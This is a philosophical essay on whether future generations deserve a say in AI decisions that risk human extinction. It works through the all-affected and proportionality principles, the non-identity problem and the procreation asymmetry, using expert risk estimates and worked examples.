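# Future generations' stakes in human extinction and their claim on present AI decisions

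## A say in proportion to one's stake, and the case of human extinction

Whether future generations have a claim on decisions that risk human extinction is partly a question for democratic theory and partly one for population ethics. Democratic theory deals with who should have a say in which decisions, while population ethics compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Extinction raises both kinds of question because it kills everyone alive and prevents everyone who would have come later from existing.

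Artificial intelligence has made the question practical. Suppose a company is about to train a system that some of its staff think could kill every human being, or a government is about to permit it. The chief executive may decide alone, or the board may vote. Shareholders and the citizens of the country where the computers are also have an interest in the result. But the danger extends to more than eight billion people, and nobody will consult more than a tiny fraction of them. Which of these people should have a say, and how much?

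A few companies make most of the decisions that matter here. Firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI choose what to train and when to release it, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes them as moving at full speed while all but begging for regulation. Governments occasionally intervene. In June 2026, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that had already been released, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Estimates of the danger vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, according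 to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The Institute's panel of AI experts was less pessimistic. Assuming rapid progress, its median member gave a 5% chance by 2050, and 10% by 2100, that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Assuming slow progress, the figures were 1% and 2%. Sudden extinction would be one such catastrophe, so an expert's estimate for it can be no higher. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that such numbers are gut feeling, and cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that present systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

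The spread matters less than one might expect in deciding who should have a say. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eighty million expected deaths, and it affects the interests of all eight billion.

### Whose interests a decision affects

The boundary problem is the question of who should take part in which decision. Most democracies settle it by territory, giving a vote only to people inside the border. The main alternative is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it. Robert Dahl and Carl Cohen gave the first formulations around 1970, as far as the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius can tell in his chapter of Bowman's edited collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022).

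The principle is most attractive in cases where existing borders deny a vote to people whom a decision could harm. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018), imagines a US government that wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. It can hold a test over the Nevada desert, where the fallout will kill Americans, or next to the Mexican border, where the wind will carry the fallout to Mexicans. It calls a referendum in the United States, and a vast majority chooses the border. If existing borders determine who votes, there is nothing undemocratic in this. Arrhenius also cites a real case, the Swedish nuclear plant at Barsebäck, just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedes chose the site through their parliament, the Danes had hardly any say, and a serious accident would arguably have hurt the Danes most. A Californian company whose product might kill people in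 Jakarta is in much the same position as the Swedish parliament, except that the parliament answered to some of the people at risk.

On Arrhenius's version of the principle, a person's influence over a decision should vary with how much it affects them. This keeps the principle from giving everybody a say in everything. Icelanders should have no say in the curriculum of a school board in Waco, Texas, but they should have some say in the teachers' use of hair spray if it destroyed the ozone layer. Not every effect counts, however. Disgust at a neighbour's reading or bedroom habits may harm someone's well-being without entitling them to a vote on those habits. Theorists therefore need an account of which interests are relevant, but they have not agreed on one. For extinction this matters little, at least among the living, because any plausible list of relevant interests will include staying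 alive.

In the same Bowman collection, Robert Goodin recalls that Dahl called the idea very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but wondered a few pages later whether it had opened Pandora's box. A friend in Latin America had told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections, since so much in their own country depended on the result. Some theorists avoid that conclusion with the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to those whom a law binds. Arrhenius doubts that this excludes many people, because even a Swede who has never been to South Africa could be prosecuted there if she went and broke the law. The principle also fits AI poorly, because a training run is not a law and binds nobody, so no one would get a say in it, however many people it might kill.

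A more practical complaint is that the all-affected principle would require a new electorate for every decision. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, accepts this but denies that it matters. He points out that utilitarians still aim to maximise well-being even though nobody can calculate it before each act; they use rules of thumb and judge the rules by that aim. The all-affected principle can likewise serve as a standard for judging boards, parliaments and treaties rather than as a procedure for making decisions. It can then apply to AI without a world referendum before each training run. This also weakens the most obvious objection to including future people, which is that they are not here to vote, because we can still ask whether a decision that ignores them is as democratic as it ought to be.

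### The proportionality principle

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey turned the idea of degrees into a general rule that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. They define a person's stake as how much the choice between two options affects that person's interests, whichever option is better for them. By interests they mean how well a life goes, broadly understood. Feeling strongly about an issue does not increase anyone's stake in it.

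Under this rule, everyone with a positive stake in a decision should have some power over it, and no one else should have a formal part in it. Equal votes and individual rights are both special cases of the rule. Votes should be equal when stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are among citizens in a general election. Individual rights apply when only one person has a stake, as in what she thinks or where she lives, and so should have all the power.

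Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply the principle to every decision, not only political ones, from scratching one's nose to pressing the nuclear button. They count the capitalist firm among the institutions that most often violate it. Defenders of the firm often reply that people who dislike how it is run can leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that leaving can sometimes substitute for a vote, for example in large anonymous groups, but they point out that most workers lose a lot by quitting. The defence fails for a risk of extinction because no one can escape the risk by leaving.

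Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer three grounds for the principle. The one closest to ordinary democratic thinking is equal respect. They argue that equal respect justifies equal votes only when stakes are similar, although people usually infer one directly from the other. If a whole nation votes on a matter that concerns one town, each citizen has the same power, but the town still has to submit to people who hardly care. They distinguish giving extra votes to those who stand to gain or lose more from John Stuart Mill's proposal to give them to educated people, who supposedly had better judgment.

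Angell and Huseby's argument from autonomy, in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (2020), starts with a person who decides alone on what concerns her alone. It then extends the idea to shared decisions: people govern their own lives more when they have more power over the decisions that affect their lives more. In their example, three people vote on three proposals, each of which matters immensely to one person, who favours it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals would pass if votes were weighted by stakes, but with equal votes each fails by two to one, and everyone loses what they cared about most.

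Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose a rival scheme that would give everyone the same total voting power, to spread as they like over the decisions that affect them. They see extra votes for people with extra interests as an affront to democratic equality, partly because the rich have interests everywhere. That worry is fair for AI, where a founder may stand to make billions. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money need not be a large interest, and that a poor community's way of life can outweigh a billionaire's return on one investment. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. How much more depends on how interests are measured. If the measure is how well people's lives go, another billion adds little to a founder's stake compared with what everyone, including the founder, has at stake in survival.

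### A vote that picks the greater sum

The remaining ground for proportional power is that it leads to better outcomes, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey support with a theorem. If each voter's weight equals the absolute difference that the two options make to that voter's interests, and everyone votes for the option that is better for them, then the option with more weight behind it always has the greater sum of interests.

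Three voters are enough to see why. Ann gains 10 units if option x wins, while Ben and Cleo each lose 3.

| Voter | Interests under x | Interests under y | Votes for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 10 | x | 10 |
| Ben | 5 | 8 | y | 3 |
| Cleo | 5 | 8 | y | 3 |
| Sum | 30 | 26 | | 10 for x, 6 for y |

By a simple count y wins two to one, but when votes are weighted by stake x wins 10 to 6. The margin of 4 equals the difference between the sum of everyone's interests under x, which is 30, and the sum under y, which is 26. The two differences match because the weight behind x is the total its supporters would gain from x, and the weight behind y is the total y's supporters would lose from x. The first total minus the second is therefore the net change in everyone's interests from choosing x over y. The same holds for any number of voters and any figures.

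Simple majority voting can produce a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, in which one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Weighted voting avoids this because the winner always has the higher sum, and sums can be ranked in a single order. However, the weights must be worked out again for each pair of options, since a person may have a great deal at stake between A and B and almost nothing between B and C.

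Brighouse and Fleurbaey state the result in a more general form that can favour the worse off. Before taking differences, they transform each person's interests with a function that rises ever more slowly, so that a unit counts for more to someone who has little. With the square root, for example, Ann's weight becomes about 1.31 and the other two have a combined weight of 1.18, so she still wins narrowly. If Ann were better off, at 30 under x and 20 under y, her gain would still be 10, but her weight would drop to about 1.0 and she would lose. Angell and Huseby reject this adjustment because they think a vote should reflect only how much a decision affects someone. But they seem to accept part of it when they say that autonomy matters more to those who have little of it.

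The theorem gives the principle less support than it may appear to. The weights are the same quantities that make up the sums, so the vote agrees with the sum almost by construction, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves call the result simple. It will not persuade anyone who denies that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. The theorem is useful because it shows exactly what a stake has to be if voting is to track the total good. Voting still has a purpose when the stakes are known, because one can often know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which way they would want it to go. Arrhenius notes that the result also holds if some people vote for the greatest sum instead of for their own interests.

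In this example, Ben and Cleo have weight but no power. Arrhenius defines a person as having influence over a choice if their preference would decide it under some possible pattern of the others' preferences. Ann holds 10 of the 16 votes, so no such pattern exists for Ben or Cleo. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that weight and power can differ in this way, but reply that the difference is small in large electorates. That is right as long as no bloc dominates. If the people who might be born later ever counted as a bloc with more weight than everyone now alive, the living would have weight but no power, like Ben and Cleo.

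### The living and those not yet conceived

Applied to extinction, the principle at first supports the familiar rule of equal votes. Every living person would lose the rest of their life, and no one has a larger personal loss at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey endorse equal votes when stakes are roughly equal, as they are here. But the electorate would be everyone in the world, a far larger group than a board of directors or the voters of one country. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that decisions with worldwide consequences call for some kind of world government.

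Living people's stakes in extinction are only roughly equal. A woman of twenty may lose sixty years and a man of eighty-five perhaps five. If years are the measure, strict proportionality would give her twelve votes to his one, but there are reasons not to weight votes this way. Axel Gosseries, also in the Bowman collection, considers whether old people's votes should have less weight, and concludes that the arguments in favour, though initially plausible, face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make a related point when they reject grading adults by competence, because a publicly acknowledged low status injures the people who receive it. A public ranking of whose death would matter least would surely injure people too. So the living are usually treated as equals partly because their stakes are similar and partly because we refuse to examine the differences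 too closely.

The actual choice is also a gamble. If a company takes the step, people may all die, or they may gain new medicines and greater wealth. A person's stake is then the difference between her prospects if the company goes ahead and if it holds off, which can be far smaller than what she would lose in the worst case. Someone with an illness that only fast progress might cure can even have better prospects if the company goes ahead. The theorem still holds if one replaces interests with expected interests (the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities), but this requires a further assumption about how to value risk.

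None of this covers people who do not exist yet, though Brighouse and Fleurbaey do mention them. They see the proportionality principle as resting on a more basic one, that everybody's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. They would give trustees the share of power that belongs to people who cannot act for themselves, such as children and future generations. But a trustee for future people needs to know what their stakes are, and that depends on a distinction that matters little in ordinary politics.

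Necessary people are those who exist whichever of the compared options is chosen. A child due next month is an example. If an AI system killed everyone ten years from now, the child would live for about ten years, and otherwise the child would live longer. Because the same person exists in both cases, we can subtract the shorter life from the longer to find how much the child would lose. Contingent people exist under one option but not the other, like a girl who would be born in 2090 only if humanity survives until then. Whether someone is necessary or contingent depends on which options are compared. The same girl would be necessary in a choice between two policies if her parents would meet and conceive her at the same moment under both.

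Everyone whose life would begin after an extinction catastrophe is contingent, because they would exist only if the catastrophe were avoided. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem does not cover this case. As Arrhenius points out in a chapter in Bowman, they proved it for a fixed population, in which each voter has a level of interests under both options. A future person has a level under survival but none under extinction, so there is no difference to calculate. Arrhenius goes on to imagine a guardian angel for each possible future person, who would vote in that person's interests alone, but the angel would still need to know whether the person has anything to lose. If not, the person's stake is zero and the proportionality principle gives them no say. If so, and their stake is the worth of their whole life, it may well be larger than that of a living person of forty, who has already had half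 of theirs.

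## Whether present decisions affect people not yet conceived: the non-identity problem

The guardian angel's client will never exist if humanity dies out. A related difficulty, which philosophers call the non-identity problem, arises even if humanity survives. Any large decision changes which people are born later, so it may not make any of them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. If this reasoning is sound, the people of 2300 have no stake in what an AI company or a government does today, even if they live badly as a result, as long as their lives are worth living.

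### How a policy changes who is born

Thomas Schwartz set out the argument in *Obligations to Posterity* (1978) and *Welfare Judgments and Future Generations* (1979), and Derek Parfit developed it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It starts from the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and one of about 200 million sperm in a single ejaculation. If our parents had conceived a month later, or even an hour later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Small disturbances are enough to change when people conceive. Writing two and a half weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ernest Partridge estimated in *The Future* (2002) that the news had reached perhaps 90% of the world's population and altered what they did, if only slightly, and so had replaced one set of possible descendants with another.

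Policies also change who is conceived. More than 15 million people have taken part in the European Union's Erasmus programme of study abroad since 1987. The European Commission thinks it may have produced over a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist if neither parent had taken part, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*. These changes spread through later generations. Alan Carter (2001), in *Can We Harm Future People?*, gives the example of one different person who has two different children, who have four different children between them. That would give only 64 changed people after six generations, but a large policy alters many births at the outset, and each new person may marry someone who would otherwise have married somebody else. Schwartz offered a mathematical proof that six generations are enough to replace everybody.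 Parfit thought it plausible that, after three centuries, nobody in a community would have been born if it had chosen the other of two policies. Releasing or holding back an AI system that changes how millions of people work, and where they live, would surely be a large enough decision to have this effect.

On the usual understanding, an act harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Parfit's *The Further Future* (1983) applies this to a community that chooses a Risky Policy over a Safe one. Much later, thousands of people die, suffer injuries or lose relatives as a result. But these particular people would never have existed under the Safe Policy. As long as their lives are on the whole well worth living, the Risky Policy was no worse for any of them than never existing. Parfit does not need to claim that existing was better for them.

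The same reasoning rules out benefits too. A generation that consumes less to leave a cleaner planet does not benefit the people who inherit it, because a more wasteful generation would have had different descendants. Each future person has a level of interests under only one of the policies, so there is no difference between levels, just as Arrhenius found in the case of extinction.

Schwartz considered the objection that the same distant society might exist under both policies, with different members, and be worse off under one of them. He rejected it because he saw no ethical ground for preferring a policy that is better for a society but not for any of its members.

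### Tännsjö's conclusion for democracy

Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* (2007), uses the non-identity argument to deny that our political decisions affect distant generations at all. He does so to defend the all-affected principle, which gives people a part in the decisions that affect them. If our decisions did affect future people, the principle would give them a part they cannot take, and so it would be wrong or at least utopian. Tännsjö does not think that reserving seats in parliament for their representatives would help, since voters who do not exist cannot hold a representative to account. He also rejects simply including everyone who can be included, because the people left out might have the most at stake, and the decision would then be biased against them.

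Tännsjö divides future people into necessary, actual and merely possible. Necessary people will exist whatever we decide. He thinks hardly any of them are left a couple of generations after a major political decision, and the few exceptions probably live somewhere so isolated that the decision makes no significant difference to them. Actual people are those who will in fact be born, and they exist because of our decisions. Merely possible people could have been born if we had decided otherwise. Tännsjö finds it hard to believe that failing to create someone affects them.

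He then imagines a choice between a future with no people, a future with a few extremely happy people, and a future with many moderately happy ones. Whichever we choose, nobody will be inclined to protest. The moderately happy may wish they were happier, but that was never an option for them. If we created miserable people, they probably would protest. Yet they would not have been better off under another choice, because they would not have existed.

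When Tännsjö presented the paper, people objected that nuclear waste is different because future people, whoever they turn out to be, have a common interest in our burying it safely. Tännsjö calls this a fallacy. He argues that each person with a poor but worthwhile life near the leaking waste must be glad that we disposed of it as we did, since otherwise somebody else would be living there. He finds it hard to believe in a common interest that none of them has individually. He still thinks careless disposal is wrong, and as a total utilitarian he can say that it makes the world worse without wronging anyone in particular. But a wrong without a victim gives nobody a claim to a vote, so he concludes that the all-affected principle does not entitle distant generations to a say, and that decisions about the far future need a different model of democracy.

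Tännsjö exempts children, grandchildren and perhaps one or two further generations from this conclusion, arguing that our ordinary concern for close descendants takes care of them. That exemption covers much of the period that AI forecasters discuss. Strictly speaking, though, a large decision starts to change who is born about nine months later, so a child born in 2040 may owe her existence to a choice that an AI company makes this year. If so, in Tännsjö's account her parents' affection protects her, rather than the all-affected principle.

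Other theorists use the word "affect" more loosely. The political scientist Michael Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, holds that our decisions inevitably affect future generations, who will have to live with the results. He says their existence and identity also depend on us. Lawrence and Reder (2025) also draw on the principle when they consider how proxies might represent future generations. Part of this disagreement is verbal. Rose means that we cause the circumstances of future people's lives, while Tännsjö means that we make a difference to how well a given person's life goes. The proportionality principle needs Tännsjö's sense, because a stake is a difference of that kind. Without it, we can say that future people deserve some attention, but we can't say how much power they should have. Gillerke takes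 roughly that position in *Establishing Intergenerational Boundaries*, concluding that the all-affected principle requires us to consider future people's interests but does not support votes or vetoes for them.

Ludvig Beckman reaches nearly the same conclusion as Tännsjö with a different argument. He counts people as affected only if the law binds them, and argues that we cannot bind the unborn because they will be able to repeal our laws. Rose replies that people born soon after a law passes will be a minority for decades, living under rules their elders made. But no later majority could reverse human extinction, so Beckman's argument offers little reassurance about AI decisions that might cause it.

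### Replies to the argument

Carter tries to refute Schwartz without giving up the ordinary idea of harm. He argues that humanity as a whole may determine who is born, but hardly any single act by one person does. Suppose a country has chosen nuclear power, and a few workers must bury a container of waste at one of two sites thirty miles apart. They pick site A, and in the distant future someone comes across the cracked container and dies. The victim would almost certainly still have been born if the workers had driven to site B. The workers therefore made that person worse off, which is harm in Schwartz's own sense.

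Partridge objects that this works only for acts too small to matter. Once an act is big enough to change policy, such as a senator's deciding vote for a climate treaty, it also changes who is born. Carter replies in *On Harming Others* (2002) that the senator's vote achieves nothing unless millions of people act on it, and that any one of their acts may harm or benefit someone in the distant future.

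Carter is right about the workers, but this does little to support the all-affected principle, because people have stakes only in particular choices. The person who dies at site A has a stake in where the container goes, but not in whether the country builds reactors, if she would not exist without them. Giving her a trustee at the meeting about burial sites but excluding the trustee from the meeting about nuclear power would be very odd.

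Carter also doubts that harming people always means making them worse off. In his example, two snipers shoot a president at the same instant, and either bullet would have killed her. Neither sniper makes her worse off than she would have been, yet each surely harms her. The example shows that the usual definition of harm fails when an effect has two sufficient causes. But the president would have lived if neither sniper had fired, whereas the people who suffer under the Risky Policy would never have existed without it. Carter concedes that he has not given a full definition of his own.

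Some philosophers assess harm by comparing a person's life with a standard instead of with the life she would otherwise have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends a threshold conception of harm, on which an act can harm a person by bringing her into existence below a certain level of well-being. The act must cause her to be in that state, and an agent who cannot avoid causing such harm must at least minimize it. If the threshold is 8 units of well-being, a policy that creates people at 6 leaves each of them 2 short, and one could treat that shortfall as a stake. But this stake is measured against a threshold, while Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem depends on differences between options, so the theorem would no longer guarantee that the weighted vote picks the option with the greater sum.

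If the threshold were the average well-being of a person's contemporaries, a policy that made everyone equally miserable would harm no one. The entry favors an absolute standard, such as the satisfaction of basic needs, and Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, also argues for a duty to leave future people enough in absolute terms. But someone who steals a new convertible from a mansion harms the owner without pushing him below any plausible absolute threshold. The entry therefore counts an act as harmful if it fails either test, the threshold or the ordinary comparison. This counts the theft as harmful, but a policy that creates people at a well-being level of 9, above the threshold, when another would have created different people at 15 still harms none of them.

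Another reply appeals to the rights of future people. People alive in 2300 will have rights based on their interests at that time, and our actions now can violate those rights. The philosopher Robert Elliot argued that we need not know who these people will be, because whoever comes into existence will have rights. FitzPatrick (2007), in *Climate Change and the Rights of Future Generations*, holds that such rights can bind us despite the non-identity problem, and Davidson (2008), in *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations*, bases a case for climate policy on rights to bodily integrity and property. Parfit answered that people who are glad to be alive might waive a right if they would not have existed without its violation. That answer is too quick, because people can be glad they were born and still object to the condition in which their predecessors left the world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia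 of Philosophy entry also holds. A right against poisoning limits what any voters may choose but does not give its holder a share in the decision, so the appeal to rights supports courts and constitutions better than it supports extra votes.

Partridge accepts that Schwartz's reasoning is valid but uses an example to reject its premise that an act matters morally only if it affects particular people for better or worse. James's father buries a container of toxic waste in the back yard and conceives James the following night. If he had driven to a legal disposal site instead, a girl called Jane would have been born. Ten years later, James and a neighbour's son, John, dig up the container and are both permanently injured. On Schwartz's analysis, John can complain, because his birth had nothing to do with the waste, but James cannot. Partridge cannot imagine a court or a legislature drawing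 that distinction. A weaker form of that premise, that a bad act must be bad for someone, appears as the "person-affecting intuition" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*.

Parfit compares two medical programmes. One tests pregnant women and treats their fetuses for a condition that causes a handicap. The other tests women before they conceive and advises carriers to wait two months while a treatment works. Both would prevent the same number of cases, but there is money for only one. Cancelling the first would leave some children worse off than they would have been, but cancelling the second would make no child worse off, because waiting would have led to different children being born. Parfit thought it made no moral difference which programme we cancelled.

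By Partridge's own account, most philosophers who have written on the problem agree with him. But Gregory Scott Crespi, writing in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, accepts that conventional ethical premises give us no obligations to distant generations, and suggests that anyone who believes in such obligations needs either religious premises or secular, non-consequentialist ones. One can also distrust the intuitions Partridge relies on. Carter notes that Bentham and Mill valued utilitarianism partly because it let them weed out intuitions. Still, the case of James is hard to explain away, since the two boys have the same injury from the same container.

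Partridge could be right in that argument without refuting Tännsjö's conclusion about democracy. Both agree that burying waste carelessly is wrong even if it makes no one worse off, but Tännsjö denies that this gives future people a claim to power.

A better reply to Tännsjö starts from *Non-identity* (Rose, 2019), a short essay on why political scientists find the problem so strange. It points out that politics hardly ever deals with the interests of particular people. Governments consider the interests of tenants or pensioners in general, whatever their genes. One could therefore treat "the people of 2300" as a position that somebody will fill. If whoever fills it has a life worth 6 under one policy and 9 under another, the position has an interest of 3 in the second policy. Tännsjö would object that no individual has this interest, but a trustee could still serve it, as the trustees of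 a school serve pupils they cannot yet name.

Parfit compared outcomes in a similar way. Woollard explains in *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* that Parfit proposed replacing person-affecting principles with an impersonal one, which he called Q. It holds that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome whose people are worse off is the worse one. Q's weakness is that it applies only when the numbers are equal. Carter notes that any long-range policy will change how many people are born, if only because it affects how many couples have twins or can get fertility treatment. A trustee could perhaps ignore small differences in number, but not extinction, which reduces the number of future people to zero.

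### Other people, or no people

Suppose a government must decide in 2027 whether to approve a powerful AI system. If it refuses, a woman named Noor will be born in 2190 and have a life worth 12 on a scale where 8 is enough. Approval might have either of two effects.

In one case, humanity survives approval, but a small group uses the system to keep everyone else poor and obedient. Maya is born instead of Noor and has a life worth 6, which is still worth living. Approval has not made Maya worse off, since she would not otherwise exist. Yet the replies all still apply. Maya is 2 units below the threshold. Her rulers violate her rights, as the government of 2027 could have foreseen. She can object to the way she has to live without wishing she had never been born, and a trustee for whoever lives in 2190 can compare a life worth 6 with one worth 12.

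In the other case, the system kills everyone in 2040. Noor is again never born, and no one is alive in 2190. No one that year is below the threshold or has rights that could be violated, and the trustee has nothing to compare with 12. The threshold and rights that protected Maya, and the comparison made on her behalf, apply only if someone exists.

Some defenders of these replies see the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges that its account may give no reason to prefer a future of people far above the threshold to a future with no people. Carter observes that a generation that had no children could use up all the world's finite resources without violating anyone's right to an equal share. Since most of us would think it very wrong to choose extinction, he suggests that morality cannot consist only of rights. Partridge describes environmental policy as a forced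 choice between better and worse conditions for future people, and he assumes that there will be future people, barring an asteroid or a nuclear war.

Taken alone, the replies therefore have the perverse result that we can condemn the government on behalf of future people if it leaves them poor and obedient, but not if it causes human extinction. Approval is still monstrous in the second case, because it kills everyone alive. Children born between 2027 and 2040 can also have an ordinary complaint, if they would have been born whatever the government decided. But all of these complaints concern lives that have begun by 2040, not the centuries afterwards.

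Real decisions about AI are gambles, and the non-identity problem applies to gambles too. Suppose the company takes a 5% chance of ending the human race, and humanity survives. The people born in 2190 would not have existed without the training run, so they cannot complain that the gamble made them worse off. If humanity dies out, no one will exist in 2190 to have a complaint. The replies based on a threshold or on rights don't give the people born in 2190 a complaint about the danger either if they live well, because they are above the threshold and nobody has violated their rights to a decent life.

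Two ways of counting the lost centuries remain. The first is to hold that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. Principle Q takes this view, but it applies only when the number of people is the same. Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) describes cases with different numbers as raising the hardest questions, including whether it would be better in itself for more people to exist if their lives were worth living. The Narrow Telic Principle, which he examines there, implies that it would not. Someone who thinks it would be better can count Noor's missing life as a reason against approval, but that is a reason for the living to weigh and does not give Noor a stake. The second way, which would give her one, is to show that never existing is a loss to Noor herself.

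## Whether never existing is a loss: the procreation asymmetry

If an AI system kills everyone in 2040, Noor's life, worth 12, never happens. Whether that could be worse for Noor is an instance of what philosophers call the existential question: can existing be better or worse for a person than never existing? *The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) makes clear that the question is how a life of a certain quality compares with no life at all, not whether being alive is a benefit in itself.

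Whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing matters most to people who hold a person-affecting view, on which one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Suppose we can fill the future with people who have excellent lives, or with the same number of different people who have hellish lives, and that people alive now will do equally well either way. If existing can't be better or worse for anyone, then the excellent future isn't better for anyone, and a person-affecting view implies that it isn't better at all. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it hard to believe that anyone would seriously accept this. Either the person-affecting view is wrong, as most philosophers have concluded, or existing can be better or worse for the person who exists.

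### Comparing a life with no life

Jan Narveson thought it was nonsense to ask whether never existing is a loss. In "Utilitarianism and New Generations" (1967), he argued that nobody's happiness increases when a happy child is born. The child isn't happier than he was before his birth, because he didn't exist then.

John Broome argued that living can't be better for a woman than never having lived. If it were, never living would have been worse for her, but if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for. The same reasoning implies that a life of constant agony can't be worse for someone than never existing, which is much harder to accept.

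Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that the argument fails at its first step. "Better for" is a relation between two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist whether or not they come about. If Noor is born, all three exist, and her life can be better for her than never existing. The relation doesn't hold if she is never born, because she doesn't exist to be part of it. Broome assumes that a comparison that is true in one outcome would also be true in the other, but this isn't so for preferences. A man can prefer his life to never having lived, even though he would have had no preferences if he had never lived.

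Even if this reply works, it implies only that survival is better for Noor if she exists, not that extinction would be worse for her if it happened. So whether she has a stake depends on what we decide, which is awkward for a principle meant to distribute power before anyone decides.

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that Noor would lose by never existing. Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, argues that never existing can, in an important sense, harm a person. Melinda Roberts assigns people a welfare of zero wherever they don't exist, so a life worth 12 is better for Noor by 12 than never existing. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that some level of welfare is equivalent to never existing, and that any life above that level is better for the person.

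Krister Bykvist rejects all of these proposals in Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen's collection *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2020). He thinks Roberts confuses having no welfare with having neutral welfare. His socks have no welfare, but that doesn't mean they have neutral welfare. A world where Noor lives contains more welfare for her than one where she doesn't, just as the ocean contains more water than a dry desert, but this doesn't make her better off. Against Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, he argues that if a neutral life is exactly as good for her as never existing, then never existing must have a level of welfare too, just as anyone who is as tall as you has your height. And if people could lose by never being born, we would have reason to feel sorry for every child a couple decided not to have.

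That last consequence is surely wrong, which is a reason to deny that Noor suffers a loss if humanity dies out. But it isn't a reason to reject Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's more modest claim, so Bykvist has a separate argument against that. He suggests that an abstract thing like courage is good because people can be good by being courageous. Similarly, a state of affairs is good for Noor only if something could be good for her because it came about. If Noor never existed, she wouldn't be there for anything to be good, bad or even neutral for her. So her never existing has no value for her, and we can't say that her life has more value for her than never existing.

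The disagreement is therefore about whether comparisons depend on welfare levels. Bykvist holds that one thing can be better for Noor than another only if each has some value for her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz hold that comparisons come first and that we derive levels from them. They suggest asking what Noor's guardian angel would prefer for her sake. The angel would prefer a good life for her to no life, and no life to a miserable one, without assigning her any welfare level if she never exists. This is a natural way to think, but it is weak as a proof because, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit, "for her sake" may just mean "in view of what is better for her". In that case, the test assumes what it is supposed to explain.

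We can also say that a life is good for the person who lives it because the good things in it outweigh the bad, without comparing it to never existing. Jeff McMahan calls this an existential benefit, and Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, allows that we can benefit people by creating them, but only in the sense of creating things that are good for them. Noor's life can then have a value of 12, but that doesn't give her a stake in the proportionality principle's sense, because a stake is a difference between two options. Someone who accepts existential benefits still has to decide whether they give us any reason to create her.

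### No reason to create a happy life

Many people think that those who never exist lose nothing. They think a couple have a strong reason not to conceive a child they know would live in constant pain, but are free to decide whether to have a child they know would be happy. Narveson first discussed this pair of judgments in his 1967 paper, and McMahan named it the asymmetry in "Problems of Population Theory" (1981). Narveson's slogan was that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people.

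Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, separates two forms of the procreation asymmetry. According to the first, which concerns reasons for action, we have a strong moral reason not to create a life if it would be miserable, but no moral reason to create one just because it would be worth living. On the second, which concerns outcomes, adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy life doesn't make it better. Frick also mentions a weaker version, on which we have some reason to create happy lives, but much less than we have to avoid creating miserable ones or to help people who already exist.

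The asymmetry is so intuitive that Broome, who argued against it for almost fifteen years, admitted he still felt its pull. He also pointed out that when safer roads save people's lives, the total welfare of their descendants is usually far greater than their own, yet nobody counts the descendants when deciding how much to spend on roads. This is good evidence that we don't ordinarily treat extra happy lives as a benefit. It is weaker evidence for the asymmetry as a whole, since some of the descendants will be miserable and nobody counts them either. That fits the view that neither the happiness nor the misery of people whose existence depends on our choices counts.

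Frick shows that the asymmetry cannot simply follow from the familiar idea that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Our reason not to create a miserable life seems as strong as our reason not to make an existing life miserable, but our reason to create a happy life seems far weaker than our reason to make an existing person happy. A defender of the asymmetry has to explain why happiness counts for far less when the person does not yet exist, while misery counts just as much.

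### Attempts to justify the asymmetry

In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) describes the usual explanation of the asymmetry, which is that a complaint needs somebody to make it. A person we create with a terrible life is our victim, but there is no victim when we don't create someone who would have been happy. Parfit stated, without endorsing, a version of this idea on which an act is wrong only if it is bad or worse for people who actually live at some time.

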